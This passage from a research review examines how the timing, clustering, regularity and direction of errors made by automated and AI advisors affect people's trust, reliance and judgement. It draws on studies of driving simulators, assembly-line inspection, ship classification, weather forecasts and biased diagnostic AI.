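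The formula above would produce this result, but so would sensible reasoning about the cause of the errors. If a machine errs independently on 10% of cases, the chance that it gets any given three cases all wrong is one in a thousand. Three errors in a row therefore strongly suggest that something has changed, whereas three errors spread over 30 cases are what one would expect if the error rate were still 10%.

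In Abe and colleagues' second experiment, experienced users quickly regained their trust in the system after a run of malfunctions. The trust of people with little experience fluctuated and only gradually became stable. Experienced operators may be too forgiving if the fault is likely to return.

Abe, Itoh and Tanaka (2002), in *Dynamics of Drivers' Trust in Warning Systems*, tracked drivers' trust and reactions through a run of errors in a driving simulator. In each of 15 trials lasting about three minutes, participants drove at 80 km/h behind a car that braked sharply once. A collision warning worked properly except in trials seven to nine. In those trials, it gave false alarms to eight of the drivers and gave another nine no warning when the car in front braked.

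Drivers who had a cluster of three false alarms trusted the system less and took longer to brake after a warning. Hesitating at a false alarm does no harm, but these drivers were still slower in the last six trials, when the warnings were correct again. Their trust ratings did not return to the earlier level either.

During the run of missed warnings, drivers braked more slowly than they did with no system at all. But Abe and colleagues measured the unaided reactions at the end of the session, when drivers had practised more and had already seen the system fail, which may explain some of the gap. The experiments also had no group with spaced errors, so they don't show whether a cluster does more damage than the same errors at intervals.

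An isolated problem can have a much briefer effect. Jieun Lee cites a 2019 experiment by Kraus and colleagues with an automated car that occasionally reached its limits and asked the driver to take over. Drivers' trust dipped right after each request but otherwise kept growing as they used the car. The formula would predict this pattern for rare, spaced errors.

### Early and late errors

Sanchez used a simulated agricultural vehicle to study the timing of errors. Participants did a tracking task by hand while an automated system helped them avoid collisions. The system made errors either throughout the session or in only one half of it. The more recent the errors were, the less participants trusted the system and the less reliable they thought it had been. Both older and younger adults adjusted their behaviour to the system, but older adults took longer.

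Someone estimating reliability over the whole session should count early and late errors equally. But someone deciding whether to rely on the system for the next case should give recent errors more weight if the system could have changed. An apparent bias toward recent errors in people's estimates may therefore be useful in practice.

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested how the timing of a single error by an AI classifier affects users' trust in it. The 364 participants each played either a military operator looking for security risks or a social media moderator protecting children, and saw the classifier's results for 14 images. In most conditions, the classifier wrongly flagged one harmless image, which came first, last or at a random point. The error was either severe or minor, as rated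 by a separate group of 117 people. Afterwards, participants rated their trust in the classifier from 1 to 5.

Timing by itself made only a small difference, with average trust of 3.11 after an error on the first image and 3.01 after one on the last. But when the error was on the last image, average trust was 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was minor. When Freel and colleagues left out the groups that saw no errors, the combined effect of timing and severity was weaker and could have been due to chance. Pairwise differences were significant only in the military role.

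The formula above treats all errors alike, so it can't explain why a minor error on the last image did so little harm. Some people apparently dismiss a recent error if its consequences would be minor. They can also forgive an early one. One participant, whose classifier got the first image wrong, described it as going "from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool".

Participants rated their trust right after the last image, so the study can't show how long the effect of a late error would last. Lower trust also doesn't show that they would have caught the next error.

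Lee and See cite work in which people who first encountered a system when it was unreliable continued to trust and use it less after it had improved. Freel and colleagues cite two robot studies with conflicting results on whether early or late failures do more harm.

One possible explanation is that people who stop using a machine may not see it improve. In the pasteurisation plant, an operator who controls the pump by hand learns nothing new about the automatic controller. Lee and See point out that this problem is smaller with automation that only provides information, since people can watch it without relying on it. The drone operator still sees the coloured frame after deciding to ignore it. Early errors by an advisor should therefore do less lasting harm, unless people stop looking at its recommendations. Freel's participants saw all 14 results whatever they thought of the classifier,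 which may be why many forgave an early mistake.

### Spacing errors when people are busy

No experiment appears to have compared clustered and spaced errors at different levels of workload. Participants in several of these studies had more than one task, but the experimenters did not vary the workload, so its effect can only be inferred.

A busy person will probably notice fewer errors, and the errors they miss can't lower their trust. Suppose the person in the earlier example is now so busy that they notice only every other error and assume the rest of the advice was right. If the five errors come in a row, trust falls below 60 only after the fifth. The person follows all five wrong recommendations, then decides alone on the next case, when the advice is correct again.

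| Five errors in 50 cases | Wrong recommendations followed | Correct recommendations doubted |
|---|---|---|
| In a row, person notices all | 3 | 3 |
| In a row, person notices every other one | 5 | 1 |
| Every tenth case, person notices all | 5 | 0 |
| Every tenth case, person notices every other one | 5 | 0 |

With these invented numbers, people cope better with a run of errors than with spaced errors when they have attention to spare, but not under high workload.

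This seems to conflict with the flight experiments, where busy people caught far more failures when reliability alternated. But the bad periods in those experiments lasted ten minutes and contained seven failures, so even someone who checked the gauges only occasionally had several chances to notice. For the drone operator, five wrong labels in a row would last only about 12 seconds. The effect of a run of errors probably depends on how long it lasts compared with how often the person checks. If so, a long cluster would still alert busy people, but a short one would harm them before they could react.

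The same number of errors can also do more damage when they occur close together. If an advisor mislabels five vehicles in one convoy, the operator may miss the whole convoy. Five errors spread over an hour are more likely to affect unrelated objects, and someone may have time to correct each one. Spread-out errors can still do more damage if missing one vehicle is enough to cause a disaster.

Noticing a cluster of errors also creates work, because a person who stops trusting an advisor has to judge more cases alone, possibly at the busiest moment. Lee and See describe research on automated hazard signs in which drivers had more work to do when they trusted neither the signs nor themselves. A busy operator who has just seen three wrong labels could be in the same position, and may go back to following the advice because they can't keep up without it.

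Spaced errors avoid this disruption, but they may never lead people to change what they do. This does no harm if the advisor is right on 90% of cases, the person alone would be right on 80%, and nothing distinguishes the cases the advisor gets wrong. But if the person alone would be right on 95%, following the advice makes them less accurate, and one error every ten cases may never alarm them enough to stop.

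## Errors that follow a rule people can learn

People who know which cases an advisor gets wrong don't need a run of errors to alert them, but they first have to learn the rule the errors follow. Research on how people learn where an AI fails largely began with a 2019 experiment by Bansal and colleagues.

### The error boundary

Bansal and colleagues call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its error boundary. This differs from its decision boundary, which separates cases it labels differently. For example, a drone advisor's decision boundary separates the objects it marks as targets from those it marks as non-targets, while its error boundary might separate vehicles under trees from everything else.

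Mathematically, the error boundary is a function that takes a case and the AI's answer to it, and returns "true" if the answer is right and "false" if not. Users have their own mental model of this function, which returns "true" for the cases on which they trust the AI. They follow wrong advice when their mental model is too generous and reject good advice when it is too strict. The user and the AI may also have different information. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips their medication, which the health record doesn't show, while the AI may have the latest test results, which the doctor hasn't seen.

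Bansal and colleagues expected people to learn an error boundary more easily if it was simple and the errors followed it strictly. They measured simplicity, or "parsimony", by counting conditions. If a hospital AI errs on young patients with low blood pressure, its boundary is one combination of two conditions. If it also errs on old patients with high blood pressure, users have to learn two combinations.

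An error boundary is more random, or "stochastic", when errors keep to it less strictly. The causes include features that users can't see, designers' decisions to accept some unusual errors in return for a simpler model, and outcomes that are partly unpredictable.

The number of features also matters because it determines how many rules a user has to consider. If objects differ in size, colour and shape, and each feature has two values, there are 12 rules that combine two features, like "small circles" or "red squares". With five such features, there are 40. A rule can also include two of these combinations, such as "red squares and small circles". With three features there are 66 such pairs, though some reduce to a simpler rule.

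### An assembly line with an unreliable advisor

To test these ideas, Bansal and colleagues had workers from the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk inspect objects on a simulated assembly line. An AI called Marvin recommended whether to treat each object as defective, and workers could accept the recommendation or press a "compute" button to get the right answer. The researchers randomized what made an object defective so that workers could do well only by learning when Marvin was wrong, not by learning to judge the objects themselves.

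Workers saw the result after every choice. They earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one and earned nothing for pressing the button, so accepting was worthwhile only if Marvin had less than a 20% chance of being wrong. If Marvin was wrong on one object in five, a worker who accepted everything would earn nothing on average, while one who knew which objects it got wrong would average 3.2 cents per object.

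Each condition had 25 workers. Bansal and colleagues left out the lowest-scoring quarter to remove people who weren't taking the game seriously. Some of the workers they left out may have tried and failed to learn the rule, so the results probably make the rules look easier to learn than they were.

One worker, whose Marvin was wrong on all small circles, illustrates how people learned. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles but kept accepting its advice on small blue ones until further losses. The worker then made a mistake on another small red circle, and after that treated all small circles alike. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45. Other people may make the opposite mistake and distrust Marvin on every small object.

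On average, workers' earnings moved closer to the best possible as the game went on. They earned more when Marvin's errors followed one combination of two conditions than when they followed two such combinations, and generally earned less when objects had more visible features. When there was only one combination, though, workers earned more if it had more conditions, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors being more specific. For example, "small red circles" has more conditions than "circles" but covers fewer objects.

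Randomness made the biggest difference when it affected objects both inside and outside the error-prone class. When Marvin erred only within the class, the share of workers who chose the best action rose to 100% over time, even if Marvin was sometimes right within the class. The share stayed close to 50% when Marvin was wrong on 85% of objects in the class and 15% of the others.

The payoffs may explain part of that failure. Accepting Marvin's advice on objects outside the class earns an average of 4 cents each when Marvin is always right about them, but only 1 cent when it is wrong about 15% of them. One loss also cancels four gains. Workers may have lost confidence in a rule that was still slightly profitable, or decided that accepting wasn't worth the risk. A smaller penalty would have made the rule more rewarding to follow, and perhaps easier to learn.

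The experiment is good evidence that people can learn simple, strict rules from immediate feedback when they have nothing else to do. However, it had no condition in which Marvin's errors were completely irregular, so it mainly compares better rules with worse ones rather than rules with no rule. It also gave people a compute button that never failed, which most real work doesn't offer. For example, a drone operator who knows when to distrust the AI still has to identify the object.

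*Navigating AI Errors*, a more recent paper published in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society in July 2026, also compares error patterns and relates them to users' mental models. Its public summary gives neither the design nor the results, so we can't yet tell from it which patterns people handle best.

### Learning how reliable an advisor is

Even when an advisor's errors follow no rule, people can learn how often it is right. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024) studied this in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* by reanalysing three experiments by Hutchinson and colleagues, with usable data from 240 students.

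The students used a set of rules to classify ships on a map into six types, such as cargo vessels. They gave an answer, saw an automated aid's recommendation and chose whether to accept it. They then saw the correct answer and estimated, from 0 to 100%, the chance that the aid would be right about the next ship. The aid's errors were unrelated to the ships' features, so students could learn only its overall reliability. In some conditions, that reliability changed without warning. For one group, it switched between 95% and 55% every 40 ships, and for another, it fell from 90% to 30% for 40 ships and then recovered.

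Strickland and colleagues tested several mathematical models of how the students arrived at their estimates. One was the "delta rule", which is the trust formula from the previous section with estimated reliability in place of trust and a learning rate in place of *a*. The model that fitted best in seven of the eight conditions runs two delta rules at once, one slow and one fast. The person normally uses the slow estimate but switches to the fast one when the two differ by more than a threshold, because a difference that large suggests that the aid has changed.

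In one condition, the slow rate averaged 0.03, the fast rate 0.35 and the threshold 31 percentage points. Suppose a student with these values starts with both estimates at 90%, and the aid makes two errors, then classifies one item correctly.

| | Slow estimate | Fast estimate | Difference | Student's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the errors | 90% | 90% | 0 | 90% |
| After one error | 87% | 59% | 29 | 87% |
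| After two errors | 85% | 38% | 47 | 38% |
| After the next correct answer | 85% | 60% | 25 | 85% |

A student with the average values would barely react to one error, lose confidence after two in a row and regain it after one correct answer. Real students varied a great deal, however, so the averages may not describe anyone exactly.

For about 83% of students, one model fit clearly better than all the others. Among these students, a model with no learning fit best for 7% to 47%, depending on the condition. This share was highest when the aid's reliability fell only from 90% to 70% for 40 ships. A model that weighted old and recent cases equally fit best for at most 9%.

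These students had only one task. Strickland and colleagues suggest that busy operators might stop tracking an aid's performance and rely on their previous estimate until they have more time. They left this idea to future work, and there seems to be no direct test of it yet. Researchers could test it by giving participants a second task for part of the session, changing the aid's reliability during that time, and checking whether participants' estimates of it changed before the second task ended.

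If people do pause their learning when they are busy, whether they learned an error pattern beforehand could matter more than how regular the pattern is. An operator who already knows that the AI mislabels vehicles under trees can stop learning for an hour without losing anything, as long as the fault stays the same. But someone who first encounters the fault during that hour may never work out the rule.

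### When an advisor fails on easy cases

People learning where an advisor fails often start by expecting it to find the same cases easy and hard as they do. Mistakes on easy cases violate that expectation. In 2006, Madhavan and colleagues reported experiments in which people looked for targets with an automated aid. People whose aid made mistakes on easy cases trusted it less, and disagreed with it more even on hard cases, than people whose aid failed only on hard ones. They also performed worse overall.

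This reaction can lower accuracy because people need the most help with hard cases. Suppose a person judges 50 easy cases and 50 hard ones, and alone would get 95% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones right. The advisor is right on every hard case but wrong on ten easy ones. If the person decides alone on easy cases and follows the advisor on hard ones, they get an average of 97.5 cases right. If they always decide alone because they distrust the advisor, they average 77.5. If the advisor's ten errors were all on hard cases instead, the person would do best by always following it, and would get 90 right. In this example, errors on easy cases therefore do less harm than errors on hard ones, but only if people don't generalise from them to hard cases.

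Anthis and colleagues found a much weaker reaction in their diagram experiment. In it, 577 people saw a generative AI tool fail one, three or five times out of ten, on either simple or complex diagrams. They then bid to use the tool for new diagrams, earning 50 cents if it succeeded. The experimenters drew a random price for each diagram, and participants who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the tool. People do best under this procedure by bidding exactly what they think using the tool is worth.

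The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If participants had expected the tool to fail as often as in the demonstration and cared only about the money, they would have bid up to 45, 35 and 25 cents. They were cautious overall, but the error rate affected their bids less than a third as much as predicted. They may have allowed for the effort of writing a prompt, or doubted that their own prompts would work as well as the ones they had seen.

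Participants bid an average of 23 cents after errors on simple diagrams and 25 cents after errors on complex ones. Anthis and colleagues report the difference as 1 cent because of rounding, and it was not statistically significant. But the standard error was also about 1 cent, so the true difference could plausibly be 3 cents, as large as the effect of two extra errors. The experiment was designed to detect a difference of about 5 cents, which is a lot to expect from the type of diagram the errors were on when two extra errors had a smaller effect.

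Average bids could also hide what people had learned. Someone who notices that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those and more for complex ones, and someone who notices the opposite pattern should do the reverse. Both could have the same average bid over a mixture of diagrams. The main analysis compared these averages, so it shows whether people became less willing to use the tool, but not whether they knew when to use it.

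The two studies also gave people different tasks. Madhavan's participants searched for the targets themselves, so they could easily tell when the aid missed an obvious one, but may have been less sure when it failed on a hard case. Errors on easy cases might therefore have damaged trust partly because people noticed more of them. In the diagram experiment, people saw every result and a summary of how often the tool had failed, so errors on complex diagrams were about as visible as errors on simple ones.

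Trust and use may also respond differently to errors. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026) cites a meta-analysis by Patton and Wickens in which higher reliability affected trust about twice as much as it affected dependence on automation. Similarly, Anthis and colleagues found weak evidence that errors on simple diagrams lowered people's expectations of how useful AI would be to them slightly more than errors on complex diagrams did. Short also cites work by Ku and colleagues showing that trust is a poorer predictor of dependence when workload is high, so a loss of trust might change busy people's behaviour even less.

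Among participants who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI, those who saw five errors on simple diagrams bid less than those who saw five on complex diagrams. Anthis and colleagues had not planned this comparison, but the difference remained significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons. People who follow AI more closely may have learned to expect it to fail on simple tasks.

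The results don't clearly conflict, because the studies measured different things. Madhavan and colleagues found that errors on easy cases made people reject an aid's advice on hard ones, while Anthis and colleagues found little effect on the average price people would pay to use a tool. A better comparison would show people every error and then measure how often they accepted the advice on easy and hard cases separately.

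Anthis and colleagues propose a follow-up study that would come close to comparing consistent and intermittent errors. It would either make the error pattern harder to notice, for instance by linking errors to unusual characters in the labels, or spread the errors at random. Some participants could also get an explicit description of the pattern. Anthis and colleagues expect that a pattern people can't make out would reduce reliance more than one that is merely surprising. The proposal doesn't vary workload.

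### Bad luck or bad arithmetic

The reason for an error can also affect whether people can predict it. A weather forecast may be wrong because the weather is hard to predict, or because the software miscalculated. Short tested both causes in experiments where people decided whether to close a school, which should close if at least six inches of snow fell. People saw a forecast that was 70% or 90% reliable, either alone or with the raw data behind it.

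In the first experiment, with 208 people, the errors came from the unpredictability of the weather, and the forecast agreed with the raw data even when the forecast was wrong. In the second, with 163 people, the errors came from miscalculation, so the forecast could contradict the raw data. People who saw the data could spot these errors by distrusting the forecast when the two disagreed, but people who didn't see the data couldn't tell a miscalculation from bad luck on any particular day.

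Short counted a forecast as wrong only if it led to the wrong decision about closing a school. The school should close if at least six inches of snow fall, so a forecast of four inches would count as wrong if six fell, but a forecast of three would not if five fell, even though both are two inches too low. People could therefore be especially cautious about forecasts close to six inches, even when they knew nothing about the cause of the errors.

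Higher reliability increased trust, dependence and accuracy, but people relied on the more reliable forecasts less than they should have. The raw data tended to help more when reliability was lower. Short had suggested that people might forgive errors caused by unpredictable weather more readily than miscalculations. The comparison between the two experiments is weaker than the comparisons within each one, because different people took part and the raw data meant different things.

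Checking the data takes time, so a busy person might look only at the forecast. They would then miss the sign that separates miscalculations from correct forecasts, and the errors would seem irregular to them, even though someone with more time could learn the rule and use it.

### Telling people where an advisor fails

If an advisor's errors follow a rule, its makers or trainers can try to tell people the rule. This could spare users the losses of learning it by trial and error, like those of the worker who kept making mistakes on small circles. For irregular errors, all anyone can give is an overall error rate.

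In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) examined why an earlier attempt to teach people when an AI fails had mixed results. Mozannar and colleagues had used software to find groups of cases where an AI often failed, describe them in words and teach the descriptions to users. The lessons improved people's accuracy when an AI helped them classify images, but not when a language model helped them answer exam questions.

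One possible reason was that the language model's errors followed no useful pattern. To test this, Stringham and colleagues grouped questions by existing labels, such as the school subject or the skill required. For each group, they calculated coverage, which is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group, and the error ratio, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of right ones. They counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, meaning the model got at least a third of the group's questions wrong.

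| Model and questions | Groups worth teaching | Share of errors covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo, exam questions in mathematics | 5 | 100% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, exam questions on health | 2 | 36.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, school mathematics problems | 5 | 37.6% |
| GPT-4o, school mathematics problems | 1 | 11.2% |

Patterns therefore existed, but they often covered only a minority of the errors. Knowing GPT-4o's one pattern would have warned a user about roughly two of every 20 errors. In the mathematics exam questions, every subject qualified as a pattern, so users would learn only not to use the model for mathematics. Other ways of grouping the questions might reveal better rules, and newer models will fail in different places. But even after training, users may still see an advisor's errors as mostly irregular when only some of them follow a rule.

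Software also had trouble finding the patterns. Stringham and colleagues tested four methods on the groups they already knew about. One method, which gave the wrong answers to a language model and asked what they had in common, came close to recovering the known patterns in some cases. The method Mozannar and colleagues had used did not, so the people in their earlier study may have learned inaccurate rules.

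In a user study, Stringham and colleagues found that teaching helped people predict when the model would fail but did not improve the accuracy of people and AI working together. This can happen because someone who rightly rejects the model's answer may be unable to work out the correct one. Teaching a rule is therefore most useful when people are good at the cases where the advisor fails, or can pass those cases to someone who is.

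Another approach is to give people more information about the situation and let them find the AI's weakness themselves. In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) had people decide whether to land a probe on Mars, with advice from an "AI Mission Computer". Each of the study's two phases had 90 participants. The AI was always right about whether to land in one phase and right 60% of the time in the other, where it failed under a specific condition that participants didn't know about.

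One group of participants first saw information about satellite positions, dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. A second group saw the same information and had to answer questions about it, and a third saw none of it. Everyone then studied six charts of the proposed landing, made an initial decision, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final decision.

Participants who got the background information made better initial and final decisions, and were better at working out where the AI failed. Their trust also matched its reliability more closely. Nobody told them the rule, so the study supports giving people the evidence they need to find a rule, which is different from warning them. Their final decisions were probably better partly because they understood the landing better, since their initial decisions were also better, and they made those before seeing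 the AI's advice on that landing.

Srivastava and colleagues set no time limit. A busy operator would struggle to read three extra screens and form an opinion before seeing the advice, and could not do so in the 2.5 seconds of the drone task. Each participant also had only ten landings after the practice rounds, so those with the less reliable AI saw about four failures. That was apparently enough for some learning, but people who had to watch other displays might have noticed only one or two of those failures.

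Explaining how an AI works doesn't necessarily tell people where it fails, and may even do harm. In *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote cover letters with an AI assistant that sometimes made ungrammatical suggestions. Those who had read about how the assistant worked understood it better and found it more usable than those who had read about what it did, but their letters contained more grammatical errors. Feeling that they understood the assistant may have made them less careful with its suggestions.

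None of these studies varied workload. Learning a rule in advance should especially help busy people, because they don't have to discover it while doing other work. They still have to remember the rule and recognise the cases it applies to. Stringham and colleagues point out that five failure patterns are harder to keep in mind than one. A single rule about something visible at a glance may be more useful than a complete list to someone with seconds to decide, even if the rule covers fewer errors.

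A rule can also go out of date when the AI changes. Bansal and colleagues describe related work in which an update made an AI more accurate but made the human-AI team perform worse, because the new version failed on cases where people had learned to trust the old one. They recommend that developers check how many of the old version's correct answers are still correct after an update. If an update fixes the drone AI's errors under trees but makes it mislabel vehicles in shadow, operators who follow the old rule will reject good advice under trees and accept bad advice in shadow.

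## Errors that always push the same way

Some advisors err in the same direction on every kind of case. Suppose a grading AI marks every essay one point too low out of ten. An essay that deserves a 7 gets a 6, which a competent teacher might also have given, so no single mark looks wrong. Two equally good essays also get the same mark, so comparing them doesn't expose the error. If the AI were instead a point too high on half the essays and a point too low on the rest, two equally good essays would sometimes get marks two points apart, and a teacher who compared them would know that at least one was wrong.

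Without confirmed answers, teachers can compare the AI's marks only with their own judgement, which may also shift. After a hundred marks that are all slightly low, a teacher may start to see a 6 as normal for such an essay and stop disagreeing with the AI. Asking a colleague won't help much if the colleague uses the same AI.

Errors in both directions partly cancel when averaged. If each of a student's ten marks is equally likely to be a point too high or a point too low, the average will typically be off by about 0.3 points. If all ten are a point too low, the average will be off by a full point. When errors are independent, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, but an error that is the same in every case doesn't shrink.

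Errors in opposite directions don't cancel out in single decisions. A student who fails an exam because of a mistakenly low mark isn't helped when another student passes because of a mistakenly high one. The drone operator also decides about one object at a time, and a false alarm doesn't make up for a missed target.

Most real advisors have some lean and some scatter. For numerical advice, the two combine as

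average squared error = lean² + scatter²

where the lean is the average error and the scatter is the standard deviation of the errors. An advisor that is always 5 points too high and one whose errors average zero but have a standard deviation of 5 both score 25. A fair comparison keeps the total error about the same and changes only the mixture.

### A leaning algorithm and a noisy one

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, compared errors that always went in one direction with errors that went in both. They showed 120 people a cloud of moving dots for one second and asked what percentage moved from left to right. After 30 trials alone, participants spent 30 trials with each of three algorithms, in varying orders. One was always right, a biased one was too high by 0 to 49 points, and a noisy one gave answers scattered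 around the correct percentage. The biased and noisy algorithms missed by similar amounts on average, 24.96 and 25.33 points respectively.

On each trial, participants gave their own estimate, decided how much weight the algorithm should have in a joint answer, and only then saw the algorithm's estimate. They couldn't copy it, so any change in their own estimates had to come from earlier trials. Glickman and Sharot don't mention giving participants feedback about the true percentage.

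| | Average lean in people's own estimates | Average size of their errors |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 0.62 | 15.03 |
| With the accurate algorithm | 1.26 | 13.48 |
| With the leaning algorithm | 2.66 | 14.73 |
| With the noisy algorithm | 1.15 | 14.36 |

The leaning algorithm moved people's estimates upwards by about two points. The effect was small (0.28 standard deviations compared with working alone and 0.25 compared with either of the other algorithms) but statistically significant. The noisy algorithm did not significantly shift estimates in either direction.

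People's own estimates were still no less accurate with the leaning algorithm than with the noisy one or with no algorithm. A two-point lean has little effect on accuracy when errors average 15 points. If those errors have a standard deviation of about 19, the lean raises the typical error by less than 1%. But averaging 100 estimates reduces the scatter to about 1.9 points, roughly the size of the lean. Measuring only accuracy would have missed the difference between the two algorithms.

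The lean also grew with exposure. Another 50 people, who worked only with the leaning algorithm for five blocks, leaned by an average of 5.03 points (0.72 standard deviations), and their lean increased by about a point per block. A separate group of 50 became steadily more accurate with the accurate algorithm. No equivalent group used the noisy algorithm, so the experiments can't show whether long exposure to noise does any harm.

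A simple form of learning would produce this pattern. Suppose a person's sense of what the dots show moves 0.5% of the way towards the algorithm's estimate on each trial. After 30 estimates that are 25 points too high, it will have risen by about 3.5 points. Scattered errors of the same size would typically move it by only about 0.7 points, and would be equally likely to raise or lower it.

Participants rated how much each algorithm had influenced them on a scale from 1 to 7. They rated the accurate algorithm about a point higher than the leaning one, and the leaning and noisy ones about equally. They had apparently recognised that both of these were poor, but not that the leaning one had shifted their own judgement.

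Glickman and Sharot calculate that the biased algorithm increased people's bias as much as the accurate one increased their accuracy, and conclude that participants underestimated the biased algorithm's influence. This comparison puts two different quantities on a common scale, so it is less certain than the shift in people's estimates. Someone whose estimates moved by two points out of 100 could also fairly say that the algorithm hadn't influenced them much. Participants rated each algorithm's accuracy, but nobody asked them which way its errors went.

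### How a small lean grows

AI systems can learn a bias from people and amplify it. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 50 people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were more sad, but people chose "sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on their answers chose it 65% of the time.

The network's bias depended on how consistent its training data were. When the labels were accurate except for a 3% bias towards "sad", the network reproduced the 3% bias. It labelled every set "sad" when the labels were random with the same bias. Random labels contain nothing else to learn, so the network matches them best by always giving the slightly more common answer.

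A new group of 50 people then did the task with the network trained on human answers. Alone, they chose "sad" 50% of the time. With the network, the answers they gave before seeing its answer were "sad" 51% of the time in the first block and 61% in the sixth. Practice alone had the opposite effect, with the original participants choosing "sad" 57% of the time in their first block and 52% after that.

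People who saw other people's answers instead of the network's did not develop a significant lean. But those answers leaned less than the network's (55% were "sad"), so this comparison alone doesn't show that people treat an AI differently. Glickman and Sharot therefore also presented the network's answers as a person's and people's answers as an AI's. Participants ended up choosing "sad" about 55% of the time in both cases, so the lean in the answers and the belief that they came from an AI both seem to have contributed.

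### Keeping the error after the AI has gone

People who pick up an advisor's bias may keep it after the advisor is gone. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) tested this with a simulated diagnosis task. Participants saw images of tissue with dark and light cells, and used the more common colour to decide whether the patient had a fictitious disease. An AI labelled each image positive or negative. It was always wrong about images with 40% dark cells and 60% light ones, and right about all the others.

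Each participant saw errors that followed a rule and all pushed the same way, so the experiments can't separate the two effects. They also didn't include an AI with scattered errors.

In an experiment with 199 people, those with the AI misclassified 35% of the images it got wrong, compared with 6% for those working alone. After the AI was switched off, the figures were 18% and 5%. In another experiment, with 197 people, those who started with the AI misclassified 37% of these images with it and almost as many, 33%, without it. Practising alone first did not prevent these errors. People who did so misclassified 7% of these images alone, but 37% with the AI.

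Vicente and Matute suggest two explanations. People may need time to start looking carefully again, or they may have learned a new standard from the AI. The experiment with 197 people favours the second explanation. Images with 40% and 60% dark cells should be about equally hard to judge, so carelessness would have produced errors on both, but after the AI had gone, people who had used it misclassified only 1% of the images with 60% dark cells.

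The same pattern appeared with images that had equal numbers of dark and light cells, and so had no right answer. People who had used the AI classified 74% of these images in the direction of its errors, compared with 53% for people who had not used it yet.

Participants took all these tests within minutes of using the AI, so the results provide little evidence about how long the effect lasts. Glickman and Sharot also leave this question to future research.

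### Warnings about bias

If people pick up an AI's bias because they trust it too much, a warning might help. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) tested this in three further experiments with the same task. The AI was wrong on 10 of 60 images, all of one kind, and participants then classified 25 more without it.

In the first experiment, some of the 175 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest got no figure. The other two experiments, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment also included a group that read the warning but had no help from the AI.

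The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of image that the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | What participants knew | With the AI | After the AI had gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| First | "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| First | No figure | 29% | 19% |
| Second | General warning | 17% | 14% |
| Second | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| Third | General warning | 32% | 15% |
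| Third | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| Third | General warning, never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

Warned groups did better in every comparison, but by very different amounts. In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the group given no figure only in the second half of the AI phase. After the AI was removed, the groups did not differ significantly. In the second experiment, the general warning roughly halved errors. In the third, it made almost no difference while the AI was on. When the AI's advice was wrong, people who had been warned classified 68% of images correctly, against 96% for people who classified the same images alone.

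In the third experiment, once the AI was gone, only the unwarned group still did significantly worse than people who had never used it. Vicente and Matute conclude that the warning reduced the bias people carried over. But the warned and unwarned groups didn't differ significantly from each other, which weakens their conclusion. Warnings in the first two experiments also didn't significantly change how people classified the images with equal numbers of dark and light cells.

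People also varied widely around these averages. In the third experiment, the error rates with the AI had a standard deviation of almost 40 percentage points, so some people must have accepted most of its wrong labels while others accepted few or none.

Most participants already knew that the AI made mistakes. In the third experiment, more than 80% of those who used it said they had noticed errors, and on average they put its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the students who got no figure made the most accurate estimate of the three groups, 22%, but still followed the most wrong advice. They seem not to have known which images the AI got wrong and in which direction. A warning that it calls some healthy samples diseased might work better than a general one, but none of the experiments tested this.

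The error figures did no visible harm in the first experiment, where all three groups did equally well on the images that the AI classified correctly. But warnings can backfire. Vicente and Matute cite work by Gaba and colleagues in which a warning about bias made people trust a model less even though it was fair.

### Explanations for clinicians

Another proposed safeguard is to have the AI explain its predictions. Sarah Jabbour and her colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this in a 2023 study of clinicians diagnosing patients with acute respiratory failure. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians saw an AI's predictions with explanations and 231 saw them without. Each assessed nine written cases for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

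The clinicians had a baseline accuracy of about 73%, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that an unbiased model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. A systematically biased model significantly lowered their accuracy, and Healthcare Dive reports that explanations did not significantly help.

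According to Jabbour, clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it implies. For example, an explanation may show which part of an X-ray influenced a prediction, but the clinician still has to realise that this part is irrelevant. Vicente and Matute cite a later review, published by Vaccaro and colleagues in 2024, which pooled many experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together.

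The clinician study shows that biased advice can mislead professionals, but not that it misleads them more than scattered errors would. Testing this would require a third model, as inaccurate as the biased one but without its bias.

### Harsh grades and lenient ones

The direction of a consistent error might affect whether people correct it. A doctor may accept an AI's false alarm as a precaution but double-check when the AI finds no disease. Vicente and Matute tested for such a difference in their last two experiments and found no significant effect, perhaps because their participants weren't doctors and neither kind of error had real consequences.

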